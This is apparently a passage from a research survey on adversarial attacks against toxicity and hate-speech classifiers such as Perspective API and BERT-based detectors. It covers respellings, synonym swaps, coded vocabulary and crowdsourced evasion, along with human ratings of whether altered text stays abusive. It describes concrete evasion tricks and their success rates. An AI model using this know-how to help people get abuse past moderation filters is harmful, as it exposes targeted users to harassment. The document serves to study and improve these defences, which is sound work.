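Kurita and colleagues checked whether their respellings and repeated harmless text hid the toxicity from people too. They drew 200 comments from Jigsaw 2018, half of them toxic, and had ten people rate 80 comments each. Nobody saw both versions of the same comment. Each version received two independent scores, which the researchers averaged. Raters scored the original as more toxic than the altered version for 14% of comments. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores, showed no significant difference at the 1% level.

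The study makes a large loss of toxicity unlikely, but a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. Half the comments were harmless and had little toxicity to lose. If every drop occurred in the toxic half, the 14% would represent 28 of the 100 toxic comments. But much of the 14% is likely to be disagreement between raters, because the test would probably have found a difference if raters had not also scored the altered version higher fairly often. Two ratings per version are too few to separate real losses of toxicity from rater disagreement.

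### Ratings of substituted words and paraphrases

Rusert and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to compare 50 altered tweets with the originals. By majority vote, 31 had the same meaning, 17 had partly the same meaning and two had a different meaning. Several of the replacements that worked well were respellings of the same swear word, which came from the vectors tuned on deleted tweets.

The crowdworkers judged meaning, however, and a tweet can stay offensive even if its meaning changes. In one tweet from the "partly" group, "shameless pig" had become "self-promotion baboon", which is still an insult. The share of tweets that stayed offensive may therefore be well above 62%.

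For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attacks, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, and collected about 937,000 altered comments that had fooled a classifier. Three people judged directly whether each comment in a random sample of 200 was still toxic, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. The raters found 88.5% still toxic, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. In a comment that was no longer toxic, the attack had changed the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle to "capable geeks".

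ToxicTrap fooled the two-label DistilBERT model on 99.3% of the comments it attacked. If 88.5% of those altered comments were still toxic, about 88% of the attacked comments evaded the classifier and remained toxic. This estimate is rough because the 88.5% is an average over many attacks. Still, replacements that remove the toxicity, such as "lousy", would have to be far more common for that classifier to look robust.

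*HateBench* (2025), a study of hate speech written by language models, used a stricter standard, counting an altered text as equally hateful only if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Three of the study's authors judged 450 texts, 30 for each combination of five attacks and three detectors. When the attack changed letters or words, 71% to 100% of the texts were equally hateful. When a language model paraphrased the whole text, only 35% to 44% were. Most of the texts that failed the standard after letter or word changes did so because the attack had altered the word that named the group, which is often the word that most influences the detector.

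Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and judged ten successful texts per combination. The table shows how many of the ten were as hateful as the original and, in brackets, the average similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with a sentence encoder (a model that turns sentences into vectors). TweetHate is an open-source detector, and omni-Moderation is an OpenAI service.

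| Attack | Perspective API | omni-Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 9 (0.78) | 8 (0.83) | 9 (0.85) |
| TextBugger | 7 (0.89) | 8 (0.91) | 10 (0.92) |
| PWWS | 7 (0.84) | 8 (0.85) | 9 (0.89) |
| TextFooler | 8 (0.87) | 7 (0.87) | 9 (0.90) |
| TextFooler, group names left alone | 10 (0.84) | 10 (0.85) | 9 (0.91) |
| Paraphrase | 3 (0.55) | 7 (0.54) | 8 (0.55) |

In every sample except the paraphrases, 70% to 100% of comments stayed equally hateful, much as in the original study. Changes of target were again the more common failure. The paraphrases that got past Perspective did worst. Five of the ten no longer targeted the same group, and several were no longer hateful (four according to the paper's text, six judging by its table). Becker and colleagues suspect that safety training made the paraphrasing model soften the text. The paraphrases that got past the other two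 detectors did better than in the original study, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

### Correcting the success rate

To find the share of attacked comments that both pass and remain toxic, multiply the two rates:

$$\text{corrected success rate}=\text{attack success rate}\times\text{share of successes still toxic}$$

In the replication, DeepWordBug had a success rate of 0.711 against omni-Moderation, and 80% of the sampled successes were as hateful as the originals. The corrected success rate, which counts only texts that passed the detector and were equally hateful, is therefore about 57% (0.711 × 0.80). Another 14% of the attacked texts passed but had lost their hatefulness or their target, and the detector flagged the remaining 29%.

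The 80% is only eight texts out of ten. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a share $p$ in a sample of $n$, gives

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p=0.8$, $n=10$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the true share could be from 49% to 94%. The corrected rate could be from 35% to 67%, even if the success rate of 0.711 were exact.

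Samples of ten are also too small to rank the attacks. If 85% of texts stayed equally hateful under every attack, a sample of ten would still contain seven or fewer such texts about 18% of the time, and all ten would be equally hateful about 20% of the time. Pooling the four ordinary letter and word attacks across the three detectors gives 99 equally hateful texts out of 120, or 82.5%, with an interval of 75% to 88%. This share gives DeepWordBug a corrected rate of 59%, with a range of about 50% to 67% once the sampling error in the success rate is included. Pooling assumes that the attacks damage the text about equally and that the 120 texts are independent, which they may not be if the same original appears under several attacks.

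An evader could exceed the corrected rate, because these attacks stop at the first version that passes, even if it is no longer abusive, and a harsher version might have passed too. *HateBench* tested this by forbidding TextFooler to change words that named a group. Against Perspective, the raw success rate fell from 96.6% to 85.2%, but the share of equally hateful texts rose from 73.3% to 95.4%. The corrected rate therefore rose from 71% to 81%. For the other two detectors, it rose from 90% to 92% and from 84% to 95%. In the replication, the same calculation gives a rise for two detectors and a fall for the third. A person can do something similar by reading a comment before posting it, rejecting a word like "lousy" and trying another.

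### Stricter limits during the attack

Researchers can also tighten an attack's limits so that it rejects more bad replacements, instead of correcting the success rate afterwards. Morris and colleagues did this with TextFooler. They first asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning of reviews, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.28, below the 4 that they considered acceptable. In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

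They then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4 on all three review datasets. Against BERT, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets. The limit on word similarity mattered most, since removing it alone brought the success rate back to 53–87%.

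The collapse may be smaller for toxic comments, which none of the five datasets contains. An evader needs a comment to stay abusive, not to keep its exact meaning, and most of the altered comments that Zhu and colleagues sampled were still toxic without such strict limits. A strict similarity limit also rejects replacements that readers would accept, because the score doesn't always match their judgment. Still, ToxicTrap's sentence-similarity limit is 0.84, much looser than 0.98. Rerunning it with the stricter limits would show how much of its 99% success rate on synonyms and misspellings depends on the looser ones.

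A later study found a smaller problem on other tasks. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers labelled 200 altered news texts by topic and judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 200 altered sentence pairs. All 400 had fooled a classifier. The volunteers' answers matched the original label for 77% of the news texts and 84% of the sentence pairs. Counting only the matching cases as successes would lower an attack's success rate by about a fifth, far less than it fell under the stricter limits.

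### What automatic scores miss

A sentence encoder compares whole sentences, so replacing the only insult in a long comment may hardly change the similarity score. A misspelling can lower the score more, even though readers still recognise the word. The replication's results against Perspective fit this pattern. TextBugger's texts had a higher average similarity than DeepWordBug's (0.89 compared with 0.78), but fewer of them stayed equally hateful. The paraphrases had almost the same similarity for all three detectors, but the number that stayed equally hateful ranged from three to eight. Both comparisons are weak evidence because they use samples of ten, but they give no reason to treat a high similarity score as proof that a comment is still abusive.

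Asking people about similarity can mislead in the same way. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. They recommend asking whether the changes preserved the meaning. For toxic comments, the most relevant question is whether the altered text is still abusive.

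Comments altered to fool one toxicity classifier can also fool another that is used to check whether they are still toxic. The last filter that Zhu and colleagues applied kept a comment only if a prompted language model and a fine-tuned RoBERTa both classified it as toxic. It removed about 137,000 of 402,000 comments and raised the toxic share from 88.0% to 94.2%, according to human ratings of samples from before and after. These figures imply that roughly 104,000 of the removed comments were toxic, about three for every harmless one. The filtered collection may therefore underrepresent the alterations that are hardest for classifiers to detect.

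A language model can also err in the other direction and label too many texts hateful. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the unaltered texts of the original study, and it disagreed with the human labels on 13.6% of them. In 70% of those disagreements, the model labelled a text hateful that people had labelled not hateful. Using such a model to rate altered texts could overstate how many are still hateful.

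### Disagreement among raters

Human ratings are not exact either. The three judges in *HateBench* reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.788, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had co-written the study and used the same two criteria, so a more varied group would probably agree less. Kumar and colleagues' survey showed that raters' own experiences affect their judgements, so the share of altered comments rated "still toxic" depends partly on who rates them.

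Ratings of the unaltered comments help to separate this disagreement from the effect of the attack. Rusert and colleagues collected such ratings for readability. Crowdworkers found 74% of the original tweets easy to read, and other crowdworkers found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read. The difference is two tweets out of 50, so the attack probably does not explain most of the 30% that were not rated easy to read.

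The same reasoning applies to toxicity. Suppose raters call 92% of the original comments toxic and 85% of the altered ones. The alteration has then lowered the share rated toxic by 7 percentage points, not the 15 suggested by the altered comments alone. Some of the 11.5% of altered comments that Zhu and colleagues' raters judged harmless may have seemed harmless to them before the attack. Kurita and colleagues' design controls for this by having different people rate the two versions. It would be more precise with only toxic comments and more than two ratings per version.

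## Comments that people wrote to get past filters

Raters usually found that comments altered by a program were still toxic, but this does not show that anyone would write them. An attack may produce spellings that nobody uses and omit tricks that are common online. Researchers have therefore collected respellings from platforms, paid people to fool a classifier, and written test sentences by hand.

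### Respellings collected from platforms

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected respellings with a method called ANTHRO. They took 18.3 million texts from nine sources, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments and search queries, and gave every word a code for its sound. In its usual setting, the code keeps the first two characters, drops later vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit. It also treats a zero as an "o" and "@" as an "a". The respellings of a word $w$ are then

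$$G(w)=\{w' : S(w')=S(w),\ \mathrm{Lev}(w,w')\le d\}$$

where $S$ is the sound code and $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into the other. With $d=1$, a search for "stupid" can return "stuupid" but not "sutpid", which starts with different letters and is two edits away.

The method found more than 600,000 respellings. People often repeated letters ("diiirty"), inserted hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), replaced letters with similar-sounding ones ("republikan") or capitalised part of a word to highlight another word inside it ("democRATs"). Many of these look like emphasis or mockery, so the collection shows how people respell words but not how often they do it to evade a filter.

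Le and colleagues then checked how many machine-made respellings occur in real comments. They used each attack to respell about 3,000 offensive words and searched for the respellings in a separate set of 34 million online news comments.

| Source of the respellings | Generated | Found in news comments | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 152,000 | 11,000 | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 19,000 | 51 | 0.27% |
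| VIPER | 19,000 | 25 | 0.13% |
| ANTHRO | 29,000 | 16,000 | 55.7% |

VIPER's accented letters and the look-alike characters that DeepWordBug used in this test hardly ever occurred. TextBugger's typos did better than the percentage suggests, because they included 11,000 respellings that people really use, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000. But for each respelling in use, TextBugger also produced about 13 that were not. The test favours ANTHRO, since over two thirds of ANTHRO's own texts were also comments on online news.

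A smaller check on Reddit used five common swear words and counted a respelling only if at least 50 people had written it. TextBugger's share rose to 52% and ANTHRO's to 82%, while VIPER and DeepWordBug together accounted for one respelling. This suggests that simple typo rules approximate reasonably well how people respell the most common swear words.

To compare the respellings as attacks, Le and colleagues used each method against BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw 2018, Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the Wikipedia personal attacks. They also repeated the attacks with a cleaning step that removed accents, turned look-alikes back into letters and corrected spelling. These are the average success rates over the three datasets, in percent:

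| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, text cleaned | RoBERTa, text cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83 | 79 | 69 | 64 |
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 44 | 2 | 2 |
| VIPER | 7 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| ANTHRO | 75 | 85 | 63 | 84 |

On uncleaned text, ANTHRO's human respellings were about as damaging as TextBugger's typos. Cleaning nearly eliminated the attacks that people rarely use in practice, but had little effect on ANTHRO, especially against RoBERTa. The version of BERT in this test lowercases text and strips accents, which turns "democRATs" into "democrats" and removes VIPER's changes, while RoBERTa keeps capitals and accents. The two models have almost the same architecture, and the large gap between them under VIPER comes from this difference in how they prepare their input.

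People wrote ANTHRO's spellings, but a program decided where to put them, using the same greedy search as TextBugger. This search made a large difference in a test on Perspective API. Perspective caught 95% of 200 toxic comments when they were unaltered and 82% when human respellings replaced half of the words at random. (Le and colleagues call this precision, but it amounts to recall because the sample contained only toxic comments.) It caught 12% when the attack used a search and could choose between ANTHRO's respellings and TextBugger's. The same combined attack produced the success rates in the paper's abstract, 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa.

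Le and colleagues found that readers preferred ANTHRO's human respellings to TextBugger's typos. They showed people an original comment with two altered versions that had both fooled BERT, one from each method. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour ANTHRO, crowdworkers averaged 0.82 on meaning and 0.71 on which text a human was more likely to have written. Professional annotators gave similar answers. TextBugger's typos sometimes produce a different word, such as "dub" for "dumb".

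When Le and colleagues added respellings from the news comments to BERT's training data, ANTHRO's average success rate against it fell from 75% to 35%. The rate was only 10% against a convolutional network that received just the sound codes. But the combined attack succeeded against that network 86% of the time on Jigsaw comments, because TextBugger's typos change how a word sounds.

Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built the *NoisyHate* benchmark from such respellings and had people verify them. They report that the human respellings have different characteristics from those in earlier machine-generated datasets. *BitAbuse* (2025) also found a significant gap between real and synthetic examples of text disguised with look-alike characters. Its real examples come from phishing messages, whose senders have different aims from people who post insults.

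### Coded vocabulary

"Algospeak" is wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation, and it includes replacement words as well as respellings. Not all of it is abusive. Someone writing about a friend's suicide may use "unalive" because they expect a filter to hide the usual word. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) distinguishes algospeak from a secret code because the people who use it want a broad audience to understand them. A stronger disguise is harder to detect, but fewer readers understand it. The paper used large language models both to recover the meaning of the text and to detect violations, and it describes a measurable boundary for text that is evasive but still understandable. The boundary may be different for human readers, who learn new codes from one another.

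Bans on particular words encourage people to write around filters. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people who promote eating disorders respell banned terms with digits and punctuation, and signal to one another with images, which text filters don't check.

Abusers can also replace slurs with harmless words. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan began using the names of technology companies, such as Google and Skype, in this way to mislead Perspective API (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, 2025). Laboratory word-substitution attacks would be unlikely to find this trick because they look for replacements with similar meanings. Adding the company names to a word list would catch the abuse but also flag every ordinary mention of the companies.

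Ali and colleagues tried to keep up with new vocabulary by updating a word list automatically. They began with 749 toxic words from published lists. A program then searched social media posts for words used in similar contexts, based on how close their vectors were, and people rejected 36% of the candidates as harmless or irrelevant. With BERT's vectors, the list grew to 1,433 words. The researchers gave a classifier an extra row of ones and zeros for each comment, showing which listed words the comment contained.

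The study tested six BERT-based models on six datasets. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across the datasets for RoBERTa and three models that other researchers had already adapted to abusive language.

| Model | No list | Original list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.2 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Detoxify | 84.2 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| HurtBERT | 81.0 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 82.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |

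Most of the gain came from the original list, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The new words added only another 0.8. The gains were also uneven. For BERT-HateXplain, the updated list was 8 points better than the original on one dataset and 6 points worse on another. Still, the results suggest that even a fine-tuned transformer can use the information in a word list. But the test sets are mostly ordinary collections of abusive and harmless text, and Ali and colleagues give no separate score for respelled or coded words.

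The evidence that old classifiers fail because language has changed is also weak. Ali and colleagues ran Davidson and colleagues' models on another collection of tweets, and accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. But those tweets date from 2016 and 2017, about the same time as the original study. Ali and colleagues also merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one label, so different definitions are a more likely cause of the drop than new slang.

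In a final comparison on 76,378 random tweets from 2021 and 2022, their system flagged 663 and a commercial service flagged 678. Both flagged 598 of the same tweets. One that only their system flagged reads "typical sigma behavior", which few moderators would call hate speech. Words that occur near insults are often not insults themselves, so people need to check any list that grows by adding such words.

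### Classifiers attacked over several rounds

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but that a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments would mark as safe. Workers saw the model's classification immediately and had two tries to earn each of five points. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the model on them and started a new round, in which a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one.

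| Round | Average score (out of 5) | Messages that passed the original model (%) | Messages that passed the latest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74 | 74 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 76 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83 | 19 |

The last two columns compare the models on the same messages. By the third round, the original model missed 83% of them and the retrained one missed 19%, so the improvement is not due to weaker attempts.

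The workers mostly got past the model by choosing different language. Annotators compared 100 successful messages from the first round with 100 that people had written without trying to fool a model. Profanity appeared in none of the successful messages and in 13% of the others. Negation was about twice as common in the successful messages (23% against 12%), as was sarcasm, and figurative language was also more common (19% against 11%). The attacks in the laboratory experiments all start from an existing insult and disguise it, whereas a person can write something equally unpleasant without the insult.

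Retraining stopped one way of getting past the classifier but not others. In a fourth round, workers had to continue a conversation, and their average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89. (The paper also reports that 77% of these messages passed both models, which with two tries per point would give a score of about 4.7. The two figures cannot both be right, but both are well above the third round's.) After one speaker said that they cooked now and then but preferred reading, a worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier judged each reply without the rest of the conversation, and this one is harmless on its own.

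Dinan and colleagues also trained a fastText classifier, which averages word vectors, and several BERT models on the new messages from this round. Without the conversation as input, fastText had an F1 of 37 and BERT 57. With the conversation included, fastText fell to 24, while a BERT model that marked which text was the reply rose to 66. On Wikipedia comments, the scores had been closer, at 71 for fastText and 83 for BERT. BERT's advantage was therefore larger on messages that people had written to deceive a BERT model, probably because the offence lay in how the words combined.

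Retraining made the model less precise on ordinary text. On Wikipedia comments, its precision fell from 85% to 71% over the three rounds, while its recall rose from 82% to 86%. As a control, Dinan and colleagues trained another model on the same number of offensive messages that nobody had designed to fool a classifier. Its precision stayed higher, at 82%, but its F1 on the adversarial messages was only 42, compared with 68 for the model trained on such messages.

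In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a larger version with 20 trained annotators, who wrote about 41,000 entries over four rounds. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 11 public datasets. Annotators tried to make it miss hate speech and flag harmless text. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, such as changing the target from an ethnic group to "the local council". Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's response.

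| Round | All entries misclassified (%) | Hateful entries missed (%) | Harmless entries flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 35.1 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 23.7 |

The paper's running text swaps the values in the last two columns for the first and last rounds, but only the order used here fits the first round's total. The order changes the conclusion about evasion. The overall error rate halved, but the share of hateful entries that got through fell only in the second round and then stayed at about a third. All the later improvement came from fewer false alarms.

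The miss rate can stay constant even as the models improve if the attackers also get better, as they did here. On test entries from the fourth round, the first model had a macro-averaged F1 of 61 and the fourth model had 76. Explicit hate remained the easiest to detect. Over the last three rounds, the models missed 18% of threats but 46% of what the researchers call animosity, which is abuse expressed indirectly.

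### Test suites

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test suite of 3,728 short sentences whose correct labels are clear. It has 29 tests, each of which checks one ability. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five of the tests alter the spelling of hateful sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences that two BERT models flagged as hateful.

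| Test | First BERT model | Second BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group, normal spelling | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| Space between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 |
| Spaces inside a word | 43.9 | 37.6 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 79.4 | 41.3 |

Across all five handwritten spelling tests, the models flagged 57% and 47% of the sentences, a relative loss of 36% and 48% from the first row. This comparison is approximate because the altered sentences are not copies of those in the first row, but the losses are close to the 35% and 53% losses for BERT under Kurita and colleagues' fixed alterations.

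The last row shows that the first model flagged nearly four fifths of neutral sentences such as "I live with two [members of a group]". If a group's name alone often triggers it, the model will catch many misspelled attacks for the wrong reason, since the tests usually leave the name intact. Its higher scores on altered text are therefore poor evidence that it is more robust than the second model.

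Retraining on the annotators' entries raised accuracy on the whole HateCheck suite from 60% for Vidgen and colleagues' first model to 95% for their fourth. They warn that the entries and HateCheck are not fully independent, because in the second round they directed annotators to known weaknesses that HateCheck also tests. Röttger and Vidgen also worked on the same subject at the same time, and Vidgen is an author of both papers.

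*Hatemoji* (2021) extends the method to emoji, which can stand in for a group or an insult. Its test suite of 3,930 cases, HatemojiCheck, revealed clear weaknesses in academic and commercial models. Models trained on examples that people had written to fool a classifier became substantially better at detecting emoji-based hate without getting worse at detecting hate in plain text.

Spelling tricks depend on the writing system, so later suites adapted the tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) replaced some of them for Arabic and Mandarin. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages with advice from local experts. Its tests for Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese include missing letters and digits in place of letters. Kim (2025) revised the English suite to distinguish hateful, offensive and clean text. A RoBERTa model trained without offensive examples separated hateful from clean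 text very well, but did far worse once offensive text was included. A high score on a suite with only two labels may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on a platform where people swear at each other without hatred.

### Who is missing from the samples

Collections from platforms contain only what somebody left online or archived. Moderators may have removed the crudest abuse before researchers collected the data, and the best disguises may be in the data unrecognised. ANTHRO can find only words that look and sound like known ones, so it would miss a company's name used in place of a slur. Rusert and colleagues reduce the problem of removed comments by using deleted tweets, but their method still depends on somebody having noticed the abuse.

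Comments written by paid annotators have different limits. Annotators don't risk suspension, aren't trying to reach a victim, and immediately see how the model classified each attempt, which few platforms would show an abuser. They also develop habits. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators reused one sentence pattern, swapping in different groups, until the researchers banned it. A model's performance dropped substantially when the researchers tested it on entries by annotators whose writing was not in its training data.

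These differences help explain why the platform collections are full of respellings while the annotators mostly rephrased. ANTHRO looks only for respellings. Dinan and colleagues rewarded any message that a worker found offensive, even one that its target might not notice. People also have a reason to respell a slur when they want that particular word to be read, but they can choose other words if they only want to hurt.

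Comment systems such as Talk, which warn writers and let them rephrase, could supply better evidence. Each warning can produce two versions of a comment, one the classifier flagged and one the writer hoped would pass. These pairs would show what real users change, although raters would have to separate writers who disguised their abuse from those who removed it.

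## Tests of commercial moderation services and large language models

Many platforms send comments to a commercial moderation service instead of training their own classifier. Outsiders can test such a service only by submitting text and recording the scores, and the provider can replace the model at any time. Perspective API has the longest public record of such tests, starting in 2017, the year the service opened.

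### The same nine comments in 2017 and 2018

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues manually added typos, punctuation and spaces to short insulting comments, mostly about climate change and American politics. The next year, Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted nine of these altered comments. They also tried removing all the spaces and appending "love", an attack that had broken every word-based model in their own experiments.

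| Version of the nine comments | Average score | Comments above 0.8 | Comments above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 | 9 | 9 |
| Altered by hand, scored in 2017 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Same alterations, scored in 2018 | 0.72 | 3 | 8 |
| Spaces removed and "love" added, scored in 2018 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

The old alterations worked much less well in 2018, but whether an altered comment still passed depended on the platform's threshold. Six of the nine would have passed at 0.8, the default in Talk, but only one would have passed at 0.5. The newer attack brought all nine scores below 0.40, the upper limit for comments that Perspective labelled unlikely to be considered toxic.

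Eight of the nine joined comments scored either 0.35 or 0.37, although they insult different people in different words. Such uniform scores suggest that removing the spaces hid almost all the content from the model and left the word "love" as the main basis for the score. A network that turns every joined comment into the same unknown-word token would produce similarly uniform scores.

The improvement on the 2017 alterations is harder to interpret because the comments had been public since the first study, so Google could have trained the updated model on them or on close copies. A test on new comments with the same kinds of alteration would have shown whether the update made the model more robust in general.

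### A model without a fixed vocabulary

Jigsaw later built a model meant to cope better with misspellings, emoji and mixed languages. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe it as a Charformer, a transformer that takes in the bytes of a comment and learns for itself how to group them. At each position $i$, the model considers blocks of one to four bytes. It gives each block a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the blocks' vectors:

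$$\hat X_i=\sum_{b=1}^{4}P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}$$

Here $X_{b,i}$ is the vector for the block of $b$ bytes at position $i$, and $P_{b,i}$ is its weight. The model then halves the length of the sequence by averaging neighbouring vectors and passes the result to an ordinary transformer. A changed letter affects the blocks around it, but it can't turn a familiar token into an unrelated series of fragments, as it can in BERT.

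Lees and colleagues tested the new model on obfuscated English news-site comments from Civil Comments. They replaced letters at random with recognisable substitutes, such as "4" for "a", and raised thePROBABILITY of replacing each letter from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points. They compared the new model with the existing Perspective model, a multilingual BERT pretrained on comments, and mT5, a multilingual transformer that uses subword tokens. None had trained on text altered in this way. All four had similar AUC scores on unaltered text and got worse as the obfuscation increased, but the new model scored highest at every level above zero. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the new model regained its original AUC of 86.0, while mT5 stayed 2.1 points below its starting score.

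This is good evidence that byte input helps, but it doesn't show how many altered insults the model would flag. Lees and colleagues altered the harmless comments too, so if obfuscation lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same while more toxic comments fell below a platform's threshold. The alterations also differ from those most evaders make. With 30% of letters replaced, only about 17% of five-letter words stay intact ($0.7^5$), so the test destroys much of the context that a person disguising one insult would leave in place.

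Jigsaw launched the model on December 9, 2021, but only for ten newly supported languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on the older system, and Jigsaw planned to move them over time. A study of Perspective on English text from around 2022 may therefore have tested either the old or the new model. The deployed version had 268 million parameters, whereas the obfuscation test used one with 102 million.

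Byte input helped little with abuse that depends on meaning. When Lees and colleagues fine-tuned both versions to recognise covert toxicity, such as microaggressions, the AUC scores were only 0.604 and 0.607, where guessing would give 0.5. An English-only transformer with subword tokens scored 0.599.

### Insults with "not" in front of them

Hosseini and colleagues had also found that Perspective gave high scores to negated insults such as "you are not an idiot". Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) repeated this on a larger scale in *Not-in-Perspective* by inserting "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's test data. They counted a score below 0.5 as correct, and Perspective was correct for 0.3% of the comments, or two or three of them.

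This method, which Alexiou and Mertoguno call an adversarial attack, produces false alarms. It doesn't help someone who wants an insult to stay online, because it removes the insult and the comment still gets flagged. The 0.3% figure also understates Perspective's performance, because some of the comments remained abusive. In one of them, according to the paper, the program negated the two words with the largest effect on the score but left many other highly toxic words unchanged. The paper's latest web references date from April 2022, so the results may be several years older than the paper.

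Alexiou and Mertoguno's proposed correction would create a new way to evade detection. It separates out the negated phrase and replaces its toxicity score $s$ with $1-s$. This works for "you are not an idiot", but it could also lower the score of "you are not just an idiot", which is still an insult. The two large test sets couldn't reveal this problem because they contain only comments that Alexiou and Mertoguno had negated and counted as harmless.

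### Updates without version numbers

Uncertainty about which model was tested affects many more studies than those on negation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes, and users could not request an earlier version. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them there.

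Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that shows how large the effect could be. Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

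Nobody had altered the prompts, so the service alone caused the change. In a robustness test, an update like this could look like a successful attack. If researchers scored the original comments before the update and the altered ones after it, some altered comments would pass only because the newer model gave lower scores. It is safest to submit both versions at the same time and report the date.

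According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and its published documentation did not mention this limit. Words that an attacker appended beyond that point could not affect the score. The average Wikipedia comment in Gröndahl and colleagues' collection is about that long, so an attack that appended words to such comments could have seemed weak because Perspective did not score the added words.

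Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026. Its closure notice cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers users no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others will be able to check results on those texts. But robustness research needs scores for newly altered text, which nobody will be able to obtain after the closure unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to do. Without the models, no one could repeat Kahu and Ahuja's attacks on the service.

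They see the same risk in OpenAI's free moderation service, where the name "omni-moderation-latest" can point to a different model after an update. This criticism is only partly right, because researchers can use a fixed version of the model for as long as OpenAI offers it. Becker and colleagues used the version dated September 26, 2024, in their replication of *HateBench*. They had to use it because OpenAI had deprecated the text-Moderation model from the original study.

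### HateBench and its replication

*HateBench* (2025) began with about 7,800 texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups, and people labelled each text as hateful or not. In the replication, nine detectors had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.84 on these texts. The eight detectors with reported scores on human-written comments from another collection scored between 0.47 and 0.66. The attacks described below therefore start from text that the detectors classified better than those human-written comments.

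The original study ran adaptive attacks on 120 hateful texts that Perspective, text-Moderation and TweetHate had all flagged. Becker and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same 120 texts, then on 120 new ones from the same collection. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The figures for text-Moderation come from the original study and the rest from the replication.

| Attack | Perspective, original texts | Perspective, new texts | text-Moderation, original texts | omni-Moderation, original texts | omni-Moderation, new texts | TweetHate, original texts | TweetHate, new texts |
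|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 77.3 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| TextBugger | 86.6 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
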